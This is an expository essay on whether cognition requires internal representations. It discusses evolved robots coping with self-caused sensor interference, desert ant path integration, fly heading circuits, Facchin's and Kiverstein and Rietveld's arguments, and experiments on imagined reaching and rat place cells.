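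Garner and Egbert also say that their result shrinks the set of human capabilities thought to require representations. This goes further than the robot results support. The results refute the argument that any creature able to cope with self-caused input must be predicting it, but they don't count against the direct evidence that people predict touch, such as the experiments in which training with a delayed tap changed when a touch felt weak.

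Recent papers still use that general argument. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes cancellation by efference copy as the "core principle" by which organisms separate their own effects from outside events. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) holds that a body unable to tell the two apart "cannot have a world at all", because every eye movement would look like an outside event.

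The robots count against the second claim if having a world means being able to find things in it and stay near them. But *The Sensation Modulating Network* treats the distinction as a property of an agent's wiring rather than a judgement the agent makes. In that weaker sense, the robot with time-dependent interference does draw the distinction without needing a prediction, since its sensor neurons are steady in the light and flicker in the dark.

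### The lamp never moves

The robots' task leaves out a large part of what von Holst and Mittelstaedt were trying to explain. Garner and Egbert distinguish three situations: a robot sits still while a lamp switches on and off, moves past a stationary lamp, or sits in the dark while its motors stimulate its sensors. Real experience usually mixes all three. In the evolved robots' world, the lamp never moves or changes, so every change in their input results from their own actions.

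A fly in a striped drum has to correct its course when an outside force turns it but not when it turns itself. The robots' task doesn't require them to respond differently when the world changes by itself. They have to find a lamp despite interference, which is a signal-and-noise problem. The robot that evolved with m² interference doesn't even need different responses to light and interference when it circles the lamp. Light on its left sensor turns it towards the lamp, and interference from its own motors has the same effect.

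Garner and Egbert would probably regard this as part of their point. They warn that it may be a mistake to think of the robot as trying to perceive its surroundings clearly despite the interference, because evolution selected only for reaching the lamp. They add that an engineer naturally includes a part that cleans the signal because engineers divide problems into parts that people can understand, such as perceiving, deciding and acting, which evolution doesn't need to do.

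A moving lamp, an obvious next test, might not change much, because a robot that always heads for the light could follow the lamp without establishing which of them had moved. To force the distinction, an experimenter would have to score the robot on whether it reacts to the lamp's movements and ignores identical sensor changes caused by its own turns. It might still help the robot to move differently, for example by stopping to check. If it had to keep turning, it would have far fewer ways to avoid the problem.

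### Could the robots be predicting after all?

Garner and Egbert infer from the robots' behaviour that the robots don't predict their own interference. They did not try to decode a prediction from the interneurons or cut the connections that carry motor activity back to those neurons. A network of ten neurons could conceivably anticipate its own interference in a way that isn't obvious from its behaviour.

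The robots' failure when interference is removed doesn't show whether they predict it. A robot that subtracted a prediction would also fail, because it would keep subtracting interference that was no longer there. Bell found the electric fish's negative image this way, by turning off the stimulus.

Other observations from each experiment are more informative. With avoidable interference, there is almost nothing in the left sensor to predict. With time-dependent interference, the motors oscillate in step with the interference, so the network evidently does not cancel it before acting. With m² interference, the self-caused part of the signal strengthens the response to light, whereas cancelling it would leave that response unchanged. These results make it very unlikely that any of the three robots fully predicts and subtracts its interference.

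These results do not rule out a weaker form of internal representation. When the artificial light stayed on, the motor surged and then fell back. A defender of prediction could say that the network had begun to discount the input its own surge was causing, but simple fatigue in the response would look the same. The time-dependent robot is another possible case. After even a brief flash, its motors and the interference they cause take a long time to settle, so its activity retains a trace of the light for a while after the light has gone. This trace is spread across the motors and sensors as well as the network, and nobody has tested whether it guides the robot in place of the light.

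Decoding alone would not resolve this. In the first two experiments, the interference is a fixed function of the motor's activity, so an observer who can read the motor neurons can calculate it exactly, even if the network never does. A failure to decode anything would not be conclusive either, because Ye's network used its actions without keeping a readable record of recent ones. Ye did find that a record lasts better when it is useful. The network trained to mark whether it was acting kept nearly all its accuracy after that training stopped, but a control network whose "actions" had no effect on its signal fell to 53.9 per cent, close to chance.

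A better test would be to feed the interneurons a false copy of the motor command while leaving the wheels and sensors alone. A robot that subtracts a prediction should then react as if a light of a particular strength had appeared or disappeared. A robot that uses its motor signals only to coordinate its wheels might well change its behaviour too, but its errors shouldn't match ψ. Even then, some would say the robot has a model, since Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one.

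### Why evolution didn't find subtraction

Garner and Egbert's search strongly favoured small changes to an existing strategy, so the experiments don't show that prediction is a worse way to cope with interference. The starting population had already converged on essentially one solution, and each new robot was a mutated copy of an old one. Slowing a motor or raising a threshold requires changing a few numbers, while a predictor needs suitable values on several connections at once. Garner and Egbert also conclude that the solutions they found were much closer to the ancestor than predict-and-subtract would have been.

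Starting from an ancestor that already had a good strategy doesn't affect the existence proof, but it matters for any claim about what evolution usually produces. The starting point isn't unrealistic, since animals also adapt bodies and behaviour that already work. However, Garner and Egbert analysed only the best robot in each condition. Repeating the search many times from random networks would show how often prediction evolves when the ancestor doesn't already have a good strategy.

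None of the robots reproduces the weakening, or attenuation, of self-caused touch that made predict-and-subtract popular, and one also amplifies self-caused input. Garner and Egbert ask what conditions would make attenuation emerge, and the experiment by Idei and colleagues suggests some. When the object stopped following their robot's hand mid-test, the top layer's state jumped and the sensory layers began to respond more strongly. Removing units from the top layer or the combining layer reduced the attenuation. Unlike that network, Garner and Egbert's robots had no reward for predicting, no separate layers, and nothing in their surroundings that moved by itself. *Evolutionary Factors Contributing to the Emergence of Prediction* (2025), from a different group, the Brain Networks Laboratory, addresses what may have led prediction to evolve.

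It is unknown whether the robots' strategies would work in a more complicated body. Each of their sensors delivers a single number, so interference that coincides with the light adds to the reading. In a camera image, a robot's own arm may cover the thing it is looking for, and moving the arm at the right moment would not make that thing brighter. Garner and Egbert doubt that this amplification would carry over to complex sensors. They also say it is unclear whether avoidance would work with many motors and sensors, although they note that prediction would get harder too. A more complicated body can also move in more ways, which may give it more ways to avoid interfering with its own sensors. For example, people hold still to listen for a faint sound, which removes the noise of their own movement whether or not their brains could have predicted it.

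## How insects find their way home without landmarks

The light-seeking robots didn't need to predict their own interference because they could move in ways that made it harmless. A desert ant has fewer options when it needs to find its nest. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the flat salt pans of Tunisia, where each worker searches alone for dead insects and other arthropods. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports that the longest trips are about 1,200 metres. The nest entrance is a hole that is hard to see, many of the pans have no landmarks, and the ants lay no scent trails. Yet once an ant has found food, it stops wandering and runs home in a nearly straight line.

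At that distance the ant gets no usable signal from the nest, and its outward path leaves no trace on the ground. The T-maze robots could use their position to store a cue because they could later sense the nearest wall. The ant's position on the salt pan also depends on its journey, but nothing around it shows where it is.

### Adding up a journey

The ant navigates by path integration, which means adding up its own movements to track its position relative to its starting point. If it walks 30 metres east from the nest and then 40 metres north, it is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres from the nest, and home lies on a bearing of about 217 degrees, measured clockwise from north.

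An ant doesn't have to remember the many turns of a real outward path. A step of length d on bearing b adds d sin b to its distance east of the nest and d cos b to its distance north, so two running totals are enough. If the ant in the example walks another 10 metres west, the totals become 20 metres east and 40 metres north, and home is about 45 metres away on a bearing of 207 degrees. Biologists call this distance and direction the home vector. An ant could store it as two totals, as a length and an angle, or in some other form.

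To update the vector, the ant needs to know which way it is walking and how far. It gets the direction mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

### Ants in the wrong place

Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual navigation in insects*, report that an ant caught at a feeder and released somewhere else runs parallel to the course that would have taken it home from the feeder. When it reaches the place where the nest should be, it starts to search in loops. An ant caught at the nest entrance, after it has finished its journey, searches around the point of release instead. Two ants on the same featureless ground can behave differently because of where they walked earlier, so the difference must lie in the ants themselves.

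Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, tested 21 ants that had walked to a feeder through a 15-metre channel. When released on open ground, the ants kept closely to the channel's direction but ran only 11.1 metres on average before searching. Other ants in the study also covered roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the full distance, so the home vector, or the ants' use of it, is far from exact.

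In 2006 two biologists at the University of Ulm, working with Wehner, showed how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres through a channel to a feeder. There they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. They then put each ant in a parallel channel and noted where it began to search. They returned the ants to the nest and tested them again on a later trip. Each group had 25 ants, and the distances are medians.

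| Legs | Average stride | Legs changed at the feeder | Same legs both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m (unchanged) | 10.20 m |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Shortened | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants take about 770 normal strides to cover 10 metres. If they count strides, ants with shortened legs should stop after the same number of short strides, at 6.6 metres, which is close to what they did. Ants on stilts should stop at 11.4 metres, but they went much further. The researchers raised that prediction to 14.25 metres by assuming a faster walk than they had measured, which isn't entirely convincing. The last column is better evidence. Ants that walked both ways on altered legs judged the distance about right, so the operation itself did not cause the errors.

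When experimenters moved the robots in the double T-maze, most of them acted according to their new position. Ants that are moved instead follow the course that was right for the place they were taken from.

### Running away from the nest

Near the nest, ants can follow a plume of carbon dioxide to the entrance. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, tested whether ants follow this plume when their home vector directs them elsewhere. They let ants run the first 2 metres of a 12-metre vector, then placed them half a metre downwind of their own nest. Over 90 per cent ignored the plume and ran away from the nest in a fairly straight line. Of the ants that had already run the whole vector, 97 per cent followed the plume.

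Ignoring a nest makes sense on an ordinary journey, because an ant may pass the nests of other colonies, whose residents attack strangers. But the behaviour is hard to override. When Spehr and colleagues kept some ants in the sun for two hours before testing them, 14 died, and 76 per cent of the survivors still ignored their own nest.

A vector of the same length does not always have this effect. An ant searching for a missing nest keeps integrating its path, so it builds up a new vector pointing back to the centre of the search. When this vector had reached 10 metres, 70 per cent of the ants followed the plume into their nest. About a third entered a foreign nest in the same circumstances. Spehr and colleagues don't know whether ants have two separate vectors or use one vector differently when they are searching. Either way, the vector affects how the ant responds to a smell as well as how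 far it walks.

Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, found another way to make an ant run away from home. They repeatedly took ants that had reached the nest back to the feeder and had them follow the same familiar landmark route home. Suppose an ant runs 10 metres home, which brings its path-integration totals back to zero, and someone then carries it back to the feeder to run the same 10 metres again. By its own reckoning, it is now 10 metres past the nest and should turn back.

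### A compass in a fly's brain

Researchers have watched brain activity track a fruit fly's heading, though nobody has watched a home vector change inside a walking ant. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes the first of these fly experiments, by Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman. They held a fly's head still and let it walk on a floating ball, whose movement shifted a picture on the screens around the fly. They recorded from a ring-shaped part of the brain with 16 wedges. At certain headings, five or six neighbouring wedges became more active than the rest, and this "bump" of activity moved round the ring when the fly turned.

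*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that the bump stays in place when the fly stops and follows its turns even in darkness. The bump can therefore move without the picture, though while the fly can see the picture, it could be driving the bump all the time, as the governor's arm angle is driven by its cause. The usual model is a ring attractor, a circle of neurons in which a bump can rest at any of many positions. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) identified neurons that respond selectively to turns in one direction, and explained how their connections to the ring could push the bump round as the fly turns in the dark.

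Shifting the bump also changes what the fly does. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers briefly stimulated some of the neurons that feed the ring, and the bump jumped to a new place. The fly then typically turned in the direction that would move the bump back, correcting a turn it had not made, and in 40 per cent of trials the bump returned to its earlier position. The researchers analysed only trials in which the bump had been steady beforehand, which suggests that the fly was holding a course. This is still better evidence of use than Fitzpatrick had when he disturbed the neurons of his simulated agent, because the fly's response matched the particular error that the stimulation introduced.

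### How an insect might store the vector

The fly's bump gives a direction but no distance. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* adopts a model of the insect brain that adds neurons that each accumulate the distance travelled in one direction. With four such neurons, one for each compass point, a trip of 30 metres east and 40 metres north would add 30 to the east neuron and 40 to the north neuron.

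It isn't clear what could hold these totals. They have to change with every step, yet ants that cannot get home can still use their vector several hours later. Anaesthesia should wipe out the vector if continuous neural activity maintains it, but not if it is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons.

The result fits neither expectation neatly. Pisokas, Rossler and colleagues, in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, found that ants set off in the right direction after anaesthesia but began searching too soon. Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, also found that cooling damaged this memory. The ants' error could occur even if insects don't store distance and direction separately. If anaesthesia halved both totals in the example, they would fall from 30 and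 40 to 15 and 20, and home would still seem to lie on a bearing of 217 degrees, but only 25 metres away.

*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* proposes a related hypothesis, that a fly tracking the edge of an odour plume stores the direction in which it entered the plume as a pattern of connection strengths. No one has yet shown that ants store the home vector this way.

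### Two totals that nobody built in

In 2005 Robert Vickerstaff and Ezequiel Di Paolo asked what kind of inner state would evolve if they did not choose one in advance. Their simulated agent had a compass and a speed sensor, and it had to visit up to three beacons and then return to a nest it could not sense. The researchers turned it to a random heading at the last beacon so it could not get home just by turning round.

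Ordinary continuous-time recurrent neural networks (CTRNNs) could guide an agent home only when it always moved at full speed, and even the best one took it home in loops and zigzags. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo then let signals change the strength of connections during a trial, which makes it easier for a network to multiply. After about 35,000 generations, a network with six pairs of connections and no interneurons guided the agent home in 992 of 1,000 trials, by fairly straight routes.

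Two connection strengths in this network acted as the running totals. Leaving aside a slow leak, they changed as

dx/dt = s cos θ, dy/dt = s sin θ

where s is the agent's speed and θ its heading, measured anticlockwise from east along suitably chosen axes. Once the last beacon had gone, the same two values steered the agent, which turned at a rate proportional to

x sin θ − y cos θ

At 30 units east and 40 north, the rule gives an agent facing east 0 − 40, and the minus sign means it turns clockwise, the shorter way round. When it faces home, sin θ is −0.8 and cos θ is −0.6, so the two terms cancel and it runs straight. If it hasn't found the nest when the totals reach zero, the same rule sends it out and back in loops, much as a lost ant searches, although nobody programmed it to search.

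If the leak reduced the remembered first leg of the example from 30 to 27 before the agent set off for home, the agent would end up 3 units east of the nest, on the side of its first leg. Real ants make similar errors after L-shaped routes, and a simplified version of the network fitted these errors well. But it needed a much slower leak to fit the ants' errors after long straight journeys. The full network largely compensated for the leak by giving less and less weight to new movements, at about the same rate as it lost old ones.

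Beer had looked for a circle detector inside an evolved agent and found none, but Vickerstaff and Di Paolo found something very like textbook coordinates in theirs. Their setup made those coordinates easy to evolve, because each compass sensor already gave a cosine of the heading, and the network only had to multiply it by speed and add up the results. With sensors that responded more like the direction cells in a rat's brain, the best agent got home in only 56 of 1,000 trials. Some kind of persisting state was harder to do without, since no solution evolved when they prevented every neuron and connection from holding a value for long.

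Cheung and Vickerstaff (2010) later proved in *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain* that only one class of neural representation of space tolerates noise during path integration. They compared ways of representing space, so their proof can't settle whether the inner states count as representations.

### Is the vector about the nest?

An anti-representationalist can agree that something in the ant persists and steers it, but deny that this state has content, which would mean that it was about the nest and could be accurate or inaccurate. Winding up a toy car leaves a lasting state in its spring, which later drives the car a certain distance, but no one thinks that the spring represents the far side of the room. Perhaps the ant's outward walk likewise builds up a state that drives the walk home and runs down along the way.

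Wehner and colleagues also end their paper by questioning "the representational paradigm". They compare it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which described the planets' movements in detail but hid the simpler truth. They mainly object to the idea that insects carry a map of their surroundings. But they accept that the ant has an internal representation of the polarised sky, and nothing in their argument counts against a home vector.

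The best answer to the toy-car comparison is that the ant's state can be wrong about something absent. If someone carries an ant 50 metres sideways, it runs to a spot about 50 metres to the side of its nest. To predict where it will go, we have to work out where the nest would be if nobody had moved the ant. The toy car also ends up in a different place if someone moves it, but its spring doesn't have the function of matching a location. On an account like Millikan's, the ant's vector does have that function, because ants that kept track of their nests got home and helped their colonies survive.

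A sceptic may still say that the displaced ant has only failed to get home, and that this no more involves a mistake about the world than a heart stopping does. Unlike the stopped heart, though, nothing in the ant has broken down. Its path integration worked properly and produced a result that no longer fits the world. This difference doesn't quite show that the ant has made a mistake about the world, since a healthy stomach can also fail at its function when given a pebble to digest.

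Ants seem to differ from the stomach in that they respond to such mismatches. When the vector runs out and the nest isn't there, the ant starts to search. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that this search is less concentrated after longer outward trips, when the vector is less reliable. Ants also correct the system itself. Collett and colleagues had ants walk north-east to a feeder, carried them south, and let them return to the nest through a channel that ran north-west. Path integration alone would have sent them south-west from the feeder. After several days of this training, ants released on open ground ran roughly west, between the two directions. Collett and colleagues think that the ants recalibrate at places they can recognise independently, such as the nest.

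The adjustments bring the ant's state closer to agreement with the position of its nest, and "the state was wrong and the ant corrected it" explains why rather well. One could describe all this purely as causes and effects, as with any mechanism, but one would still have to explain why the adjustments improve the agreement.

### A scheme for places

The home vector clearly meets the first two of Haugeland's conditions. The ant can't sense the nest for most of the journey, and an inner state guides it instead. His third condition, that the stand-in must belong to a general scheme, is open to dispute. The vector can take many values, with similar values for neighbouring places, but the governor's arm angle also varies over a range. And if an ant could only ever keep track of one nest, the vector would hardly count as part of a general scheme.

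However, ants can also head for a feeder along a line they have never walked. Collett and colleagues trained ants to reach a feeder through a channel that hid the landscape, then shortened the channel so that the ants came out on open ground. The ants kept running towards the feeder. When the experimenters also rotated the channel by 38 degrees, the ants changed course as soon as they left it and headed for the feeder's approximate location.

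To head straight for a feeder it has visited before, an ant has to recall the feeder's position and subtract its own. If the feeder is 15 metres north of the nest and the ant is 5 metres east of the nest, it needs to go 15 metres north and 5 metres west. The same kind of internal state can therefore stand for the ant's position or the feeder's, and combining the two gives a new route. This is a little like a mapmaker adding a school to a map with the same conventions used for the church.

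The ant's scheme is a very small map, if it is a map at all. It covers only locations, and Wehner and colleagues found no evidence that ants or bees connect familiar places into a larger plan. Haugeland didn't say how general a scheme has to be. The ant's is much narrower than a language or a street map, but it differs from gastric juices, his example of something that fails the condition, because they provide nothing that an animal could store for one meal and subtract from another.

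## Thought about things that are not present

A desert ant finds nothing on the salt pan to show where its nest is, so it must carry that information itself. People also deal with absent things when they plan a trip, remember a house or imagine an accident, but they mostly do so among signs, notes, phones and other people. The reactive robots in the T-maze preserved a cue by staying close to a wall. If people's surroundings help them in a similar way, much planning and remembering might need no internal representation of the absent thing.

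### Finding a cathedral on a first visit

Facchin bases his main argument against the representation-hungry challenge on the possibility that something else nearby may supply information about a target even when the target itself sends the agent no usable signal. Clark and Toribio can conclude that the agent needs an inner stand-in only if they assume that surroundings without the target generally lack information about it too. Facchin calls this assumption the "informational unavailability presupposition" and argues that it is false.

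Facchin's main example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first trip to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, which he puts about 60 kilometres away. He stipulates that she has no mental map of the city. She takes a train to the central station, changes to the yellow metro line, gets off at Duomo and climbs the stairs to the square. At each stage she can use signs, a metro map, her phone or a passer-by's advice.

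Facchin adds many more cases. Expert bartenders line up glasses to match the drinks ordered, so they don't have to keep the order in mind. Sudoku solvers mark the possible numbers in each empty cell. Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen to see where it fits. A cook who keeps the washed mushrooms in a separate pile can see at once which are clean. Some wasps mark the places they have visited with a chemical. Jumping spiders choose a route to their prey with a kind of dance that brings the most direct path into view.

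These agents don't all get the same amount of help:

| Agent | What is absent | Where the information is | What the agent still has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | The cathedral | Signs, maps, passers-by | The destination, and the ability to read |
| Bartender | The customers' order | The row of glasses | Which drink goes in which glass |
| Sudoku solver | The number missing from a cell | Marks in the cell | The rules of the game |
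| Wasp | Its earlier visit | A chemical mark | A fixed response to the mark |

The wasp is the most similar to the T-maze robots, because it needs only a reflex once the mark is there. The traveller has to supply much more than a reflex.

### Clark on external aids

Clark himself later made a similar argument. According to Facchin, he held in 2005 and 2008 that external aids can make internal representations of the same information redundant, and that they turn challenges like the representation-hungry one "on their head". But he did not conclude that people have no internal representations.

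Clark also counts language as an aid. In *Representation*, Salay quotes a 2006 paper in which Clark describes words as tools that "discipline and stabilize" reasoning and recall. Clark thinks that brains are good at completing patterns but poor at working through a problem in logical steps, and that sentences help because they have a logic-like structure.

But people can use words silently. If Benedetta memorises "train, then yellow line" at the airport and repeats it to herself on the way, she is using the words in place of a metro line she hasn't reached yet. The words began as an aid outside her head, but they are now inside it and look like an internal representation.

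Salay accepts this and takes a middle position, on which people and animals perceive the world without representing it, but language gives people a second, representational system that they use to reason and plan. One difficulty Salay raises is that scrub jays have no language, yet can respond to what happened in the past, and to where and when it happened.

### Choosing a sign, and dreaming

The obvious objection to the Milan example is that Benedetta has to interpret the signs, because the shape of an exit sign doesn't show where the exit is. She also has to follow the signs to the metro and ignore the signs to the toilets. Perhaps she needs internal representations both to interpret the signs and to choose which ones to follow.

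Facchin replies that this changes the subject. He claims only that the information is available to Benedetta, so he doesn't have to explain how she uses it. He also denies that selecting information always takes representations. Female crickets find males by their song, and a robot cricket built by Barbara Webb does the same. Neither has to pick the song out from other sounds, because their bodies filter out most of them. A system that used representations to select information would need some way to select among those representations, and Facchin thinks this leads to an infinite regress.

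The cricket is a poor model for Benedetta because it always needs the same kind of song. If she had wanted to see a football match, the same signs in the same station would have led her to the stadium. Nothing in the station determines where she wants to go, so she has to remember her destination, perhaps only as the word "Duomo", and use it to choose her route while the cathedral is still out of sight. This avoids the regress because she can compare one remembered word with each sign she passes without first choosing among other inner items.

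Most of Facchin's human examples also rely on public representations such as signs, maps and written marks. He notes that many philosophers think these get their meaning from representations in people's minds. If they are right, public representations are not much help in explaining thought without internal ones. An anti-representationalist would need another account of how signs get their meaning.

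Dreams and spontaneous memories are harder cases, because they seem to have no outside source. Facchin admits that dreaming looks extremely hard to explain without representations. But he argues that such cases are exceptional, since people usually think in informative surroundings, and that a few exceptions can't support a claim about what is generally true.

He is right about the presupposition as he words it, but Clark and Toribio don't need the words "in general". Against opponents who deny internal representations altogether, it is enough that people sometimes think successfully about things on which their surroundings supply no information, however often they have help. (Dreams aren't even rare.)

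Facchin's argument does show that the absence criterion is too loose. A problem should count as representation-hungry only if the agent can't get the information from anything else within reach. Benedetta's journey mostly fails this stricter test. The ant's journey home passes it, as does the macaque's encounter with a rival when no other monkey is near. So does recalling a childhood home while sitting in an unfamiliar room.

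Facchin removes cases from the list of hard cases by finding an outside source of information in each. The remaining cases are on the list because they lack such a source, so his success with the others gives little reason to expect that the same kind of explanation will cover them.

### Is ordinary seeing representation-hungry?

Facchin's second argument grants the presupposition and tries to show that anti-representationalists have met the challenge anyway. It starts from what representationalists themselves say about perception and movement:

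1. Representationalists hold that the image on the retina is ambiguous. A sphere casts the same circular image as one twice as large and twice as far away. By their standard, then, seeing meets the unruly-inputs criterion.
2. They also hold that signals from a moving body reach the brain too late to guide the movement. For the purposes of control the body is absent, so moving it meets the absence criterion.
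3. Coordinating perception and movement is therefore a representation-hungry problem.
4. Clark and Toribio concede that some simple robots coordinate the two without internal representations.
5. So anti-representationalists have been solving representation-hungry problems all along.

The argument goes wrong at the third step, because how unruly or late a signal is depends on the agent. Brooks's robot Allen avoided obstacles with sonar, which measures distance directly, so a large, distant object and a small, near one gave it different readings. Delays also vary between agents. Suppose signals from a person's hand take a tenth of a second to have an effect. If the hand is moving at 1 metre per second, it travels 10 centimetres in that time. A robot moving at 5 centimetres per second with a delay of a hundredth of a second travels only half a millimetre, which it can ignore. Representationalists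 can therefore consistently say that the person faces a representation-hungry problem and the robot doesn't.

The argument from embodied counterexamples works against the claim that *every* agent needs internal representations to sense and move. But explaining how a robot avoids a wall doesn't explain how someone remembers a house, and solving one representation-hungry problem without representations doesn't solve them all.

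Facchin anticipates the objection that Clark and Toribio had more sophisticated thought in mind. He replies that they would have said so if they had, and that anti-representationalists have in any case offered accounts of pretence, mathematics, imagination and decision making. Those accounts matter more than what Clark and Toribio meant, because they are attempts to explain the hard cases directly.

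### Plans and memories as readiness to act

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) give one of the fullest accounts in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*. They start from affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to someone with the right skills, such as sitting on a chair. Even a bacterium that swims away from a harmful substance is dealing with a danger that lies ahead. An expert ice climber prepares for the whole route as well as the next hold. Kiverstein and Rietveld think planning is a more complex form of the same skill, reaching further in space and time. They accept the controversial consequence that our ancestors needed no internal representations at any stage of evolution.

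In Kiverstein and Rietveld's main example, an office worker has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. The worker looks at a watch, leaves the office in time, locks the door and takes the usual route to the station. The train is out of sight on the other side of town, but each step uses something present, and the longer activity of getting home constrains these shorter steps. Kiverstein and Rietveld describe the worker as in a state of "action-readiness" throughout.

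This is a plausible description of a routine afternoon, but it is less clear that the description does without representations. If the railway cancels the train and the worker doesn't hear about it, the worker will still hurry to the station. The worker's readiness still guides behaviour in the train's absence, even though it no longer fits the facts. Kiverstein and Rietveld themselves define a representation as a state that stands in for something absent and can be correct or incorrect.

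Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss an example from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who imagines going back to the New Jersey house where he grew up in the 1970s. He can describe its layout and the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Like Degenaar and Myin, they treat such imagery as a re-enactment of perception, which needs representations only if perception does. On their account, Shapiro pretends to do what he once did when he looked round the room.

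They consider the objection that Shapiro would need an internal model to guide the pretence. Someone who rotates a wooden block can watch it turn, but someone who imagines rotating it has no block to watch, so something else must determine how it looks after each turn. They reply that a person's patterns of readiness systematically match the affordances in the surroundings, and that the person can use this attunement even when the affordances are missing, so no model in the head is needed.

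The reply works better for a block than for the bedroom. Wooden blocks are still around to keep a person's skills attuned to them, but the poster may have disappeared decades ago. Any remaining match is between Shapiro's present state and the room as it once was. That state determines what he says about the room, and it can be wrong, as in Kiverstein and Rietveld's own example of remembering green walls as blue. They concede that they can't give a full account of every kind of representation-hungry cognition in one paper, and they treat abstract thought and creative imagination only briefly.

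Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition*, focus on regularities in the surroundings. An animal can follow a pheromone to food it does not yet sense, and a person can go to the refrigerator for a beer they do not yet see, because pheromones regularly occur with food and refrigerators with beer. A more ambitious example is an architect who designs an exhibit around how future visitors will behave.

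Regular connections explain the usual trip to the refrigerator well. But someone who drank the last bottle the night before won't look for another, while a housemate who was out that evening will. The refrigerator looks the same to both, so the difference must come from something the first person has kept since that night.

### Judging a reach with a rod

Clark named thoughts about the outcome of imagined actions as a representation-hungry case. Anti-representationalists can point to at least one experiment on such thoughts. In *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction*, van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2000) later asked people whether they could reach an object with a rod, without letting them try. Facchin cites this experiment, and Degenaar and Myin report that the philosopher Anthony Chemero does too.

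The researchers first measured how far each of 14 people could reach by leaning forward with both feet flat on the floor. They then stood each person 75 centimetres too far away to reach a plastic cylinder on a small table, so a rod had to be about 75 centimetres long to reach it, whatever the person's height. The person held one rod after another, said whether each would reach the cylinder, and never learned whether the answer was right. The rods ranged from 57 to 91.5 centimetres in steps of 1.5, too small a difference to notice from one rod to the next. They came in increasing, decreasing or random order, depending on the series. Each person made 480 judgements.

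Two people said yes even to the shortest rods, so the researchers left them out. The other 12 also overestimated their reach. On average, they switched between no and yes at 66.9 centimetres when the rods got longer, 70.7 when the rods got shorter, and 69.2 when the order was random.

Van Rooij and colleagues explain the switches with a model that has two attractors, one for "yes" and one for "no":

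V(x) = kx − ½x² + ¼x⁴

Here x is the judgement, and V can be pictured as a landscape in which a ball rolls into the nearest valley. Changing k tilts the landscape. When k is below about −0.385 there is only a "no" valley, and when it is above 0.385 there is only a "yes" valley. Between those values both valleys exist, and the ball stays in the one it is already in. If k depended only on the length of the rod, people would stick with their previous answer for too long. They would switch to yes at a longer length when the rods were getting longer than the length at which they switched back to no when the rods were getting shorter.

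This effect, called hysteresis, appeared in only 20 of the paired up-and-down series. In 66 pairs people did the opposite and switched early, and in 6 they switched at the same length both ways. (The report gives the total as 91, though these counts add up to 92.) To allow for early switching, the model makes k depend on past answers as well:

k = λ + (N_no − N_yes) S

λ is proportional to the rod's length, N_no and N_yes grow with the number of times the person has given each answer, and S is a personal factor that can change during the experiment. Each "no" makes a "yes" more likely later. Suppose there are 20 rods, λ rises from −1 in steps of 0.1, and N_no and N_yes are simple counts. The table shows the shortest rod that gets a "yes" when the series goes up and then comes down.

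| S | Going up | Coming down | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rod 15 | Rod 8 | Sticks with the old answer |
| 0.04 | Rod 11 | Rod 11 | Switches at the same length |
| 0.1 | Rod 8 | Rod 17 | Switches early |

Since nobody can measure S, the model could have fit any of the three patterns. A better test is its prediction that early switching should be more common after a long run of one answer. People said yes more often than no, so the effect should have been stronger when the rods first got longer and then shorter. Early switching did outnumber hysteresis by more in those pairs, 37 to 6, compared with 29 to 14 when the rods first got shorter. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

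Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that such predictions are better understood in terms of changing attractors than stable representations. In their fuller paper, *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002), they say more cautiously that the judgements "can be understood" this way.

The cautious wording is right because the model explains how an answer depends on earlier answers but takes λ as given. To form a tendency to say yes, a person has to combine the rod's length, the distance to the table and their own reach. Clark expected an inner model of the situation at this stage, which the equations leave out. Someone could simulate the whole reach in their head and still switch answers exactly as the model predicts.

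The task may also be too easy to be strong evidence. The reach is imaginary, but the person is holding the rod and can see the table. People might judge the reach by looking, much as they judge whether a shelf is too high. In a harder version, experimenters would take away the rod and cover the table before asking the question.

### Rats that activate patterns for distant places

Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity that corresponds to places other than where the animal is. In the hippocampus, a brain region critical for memory, some neurons fire mainly when a rat is in a particular place. Each location has its own pattern of activity, so a computer can infer the rat's location from this activity. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats could deliberately produce the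 pattern for a place while they were somewhere else.

Each rat first ran on a ball in a virtual arena for about 40 minutes, towards a tall marker that kept moving to new places. The researchers trained a computer to match patterns of hippocampal activity to locations in the arena. They then disconnected the ball, so running had no effect. In one task, the rat moved through the arena to whatever location its hippocampal activity indicated. In the other, the rat stayed at the centre and its hippocampal activity moved a virtual object. It got a reward for as long as the object touched the marker.

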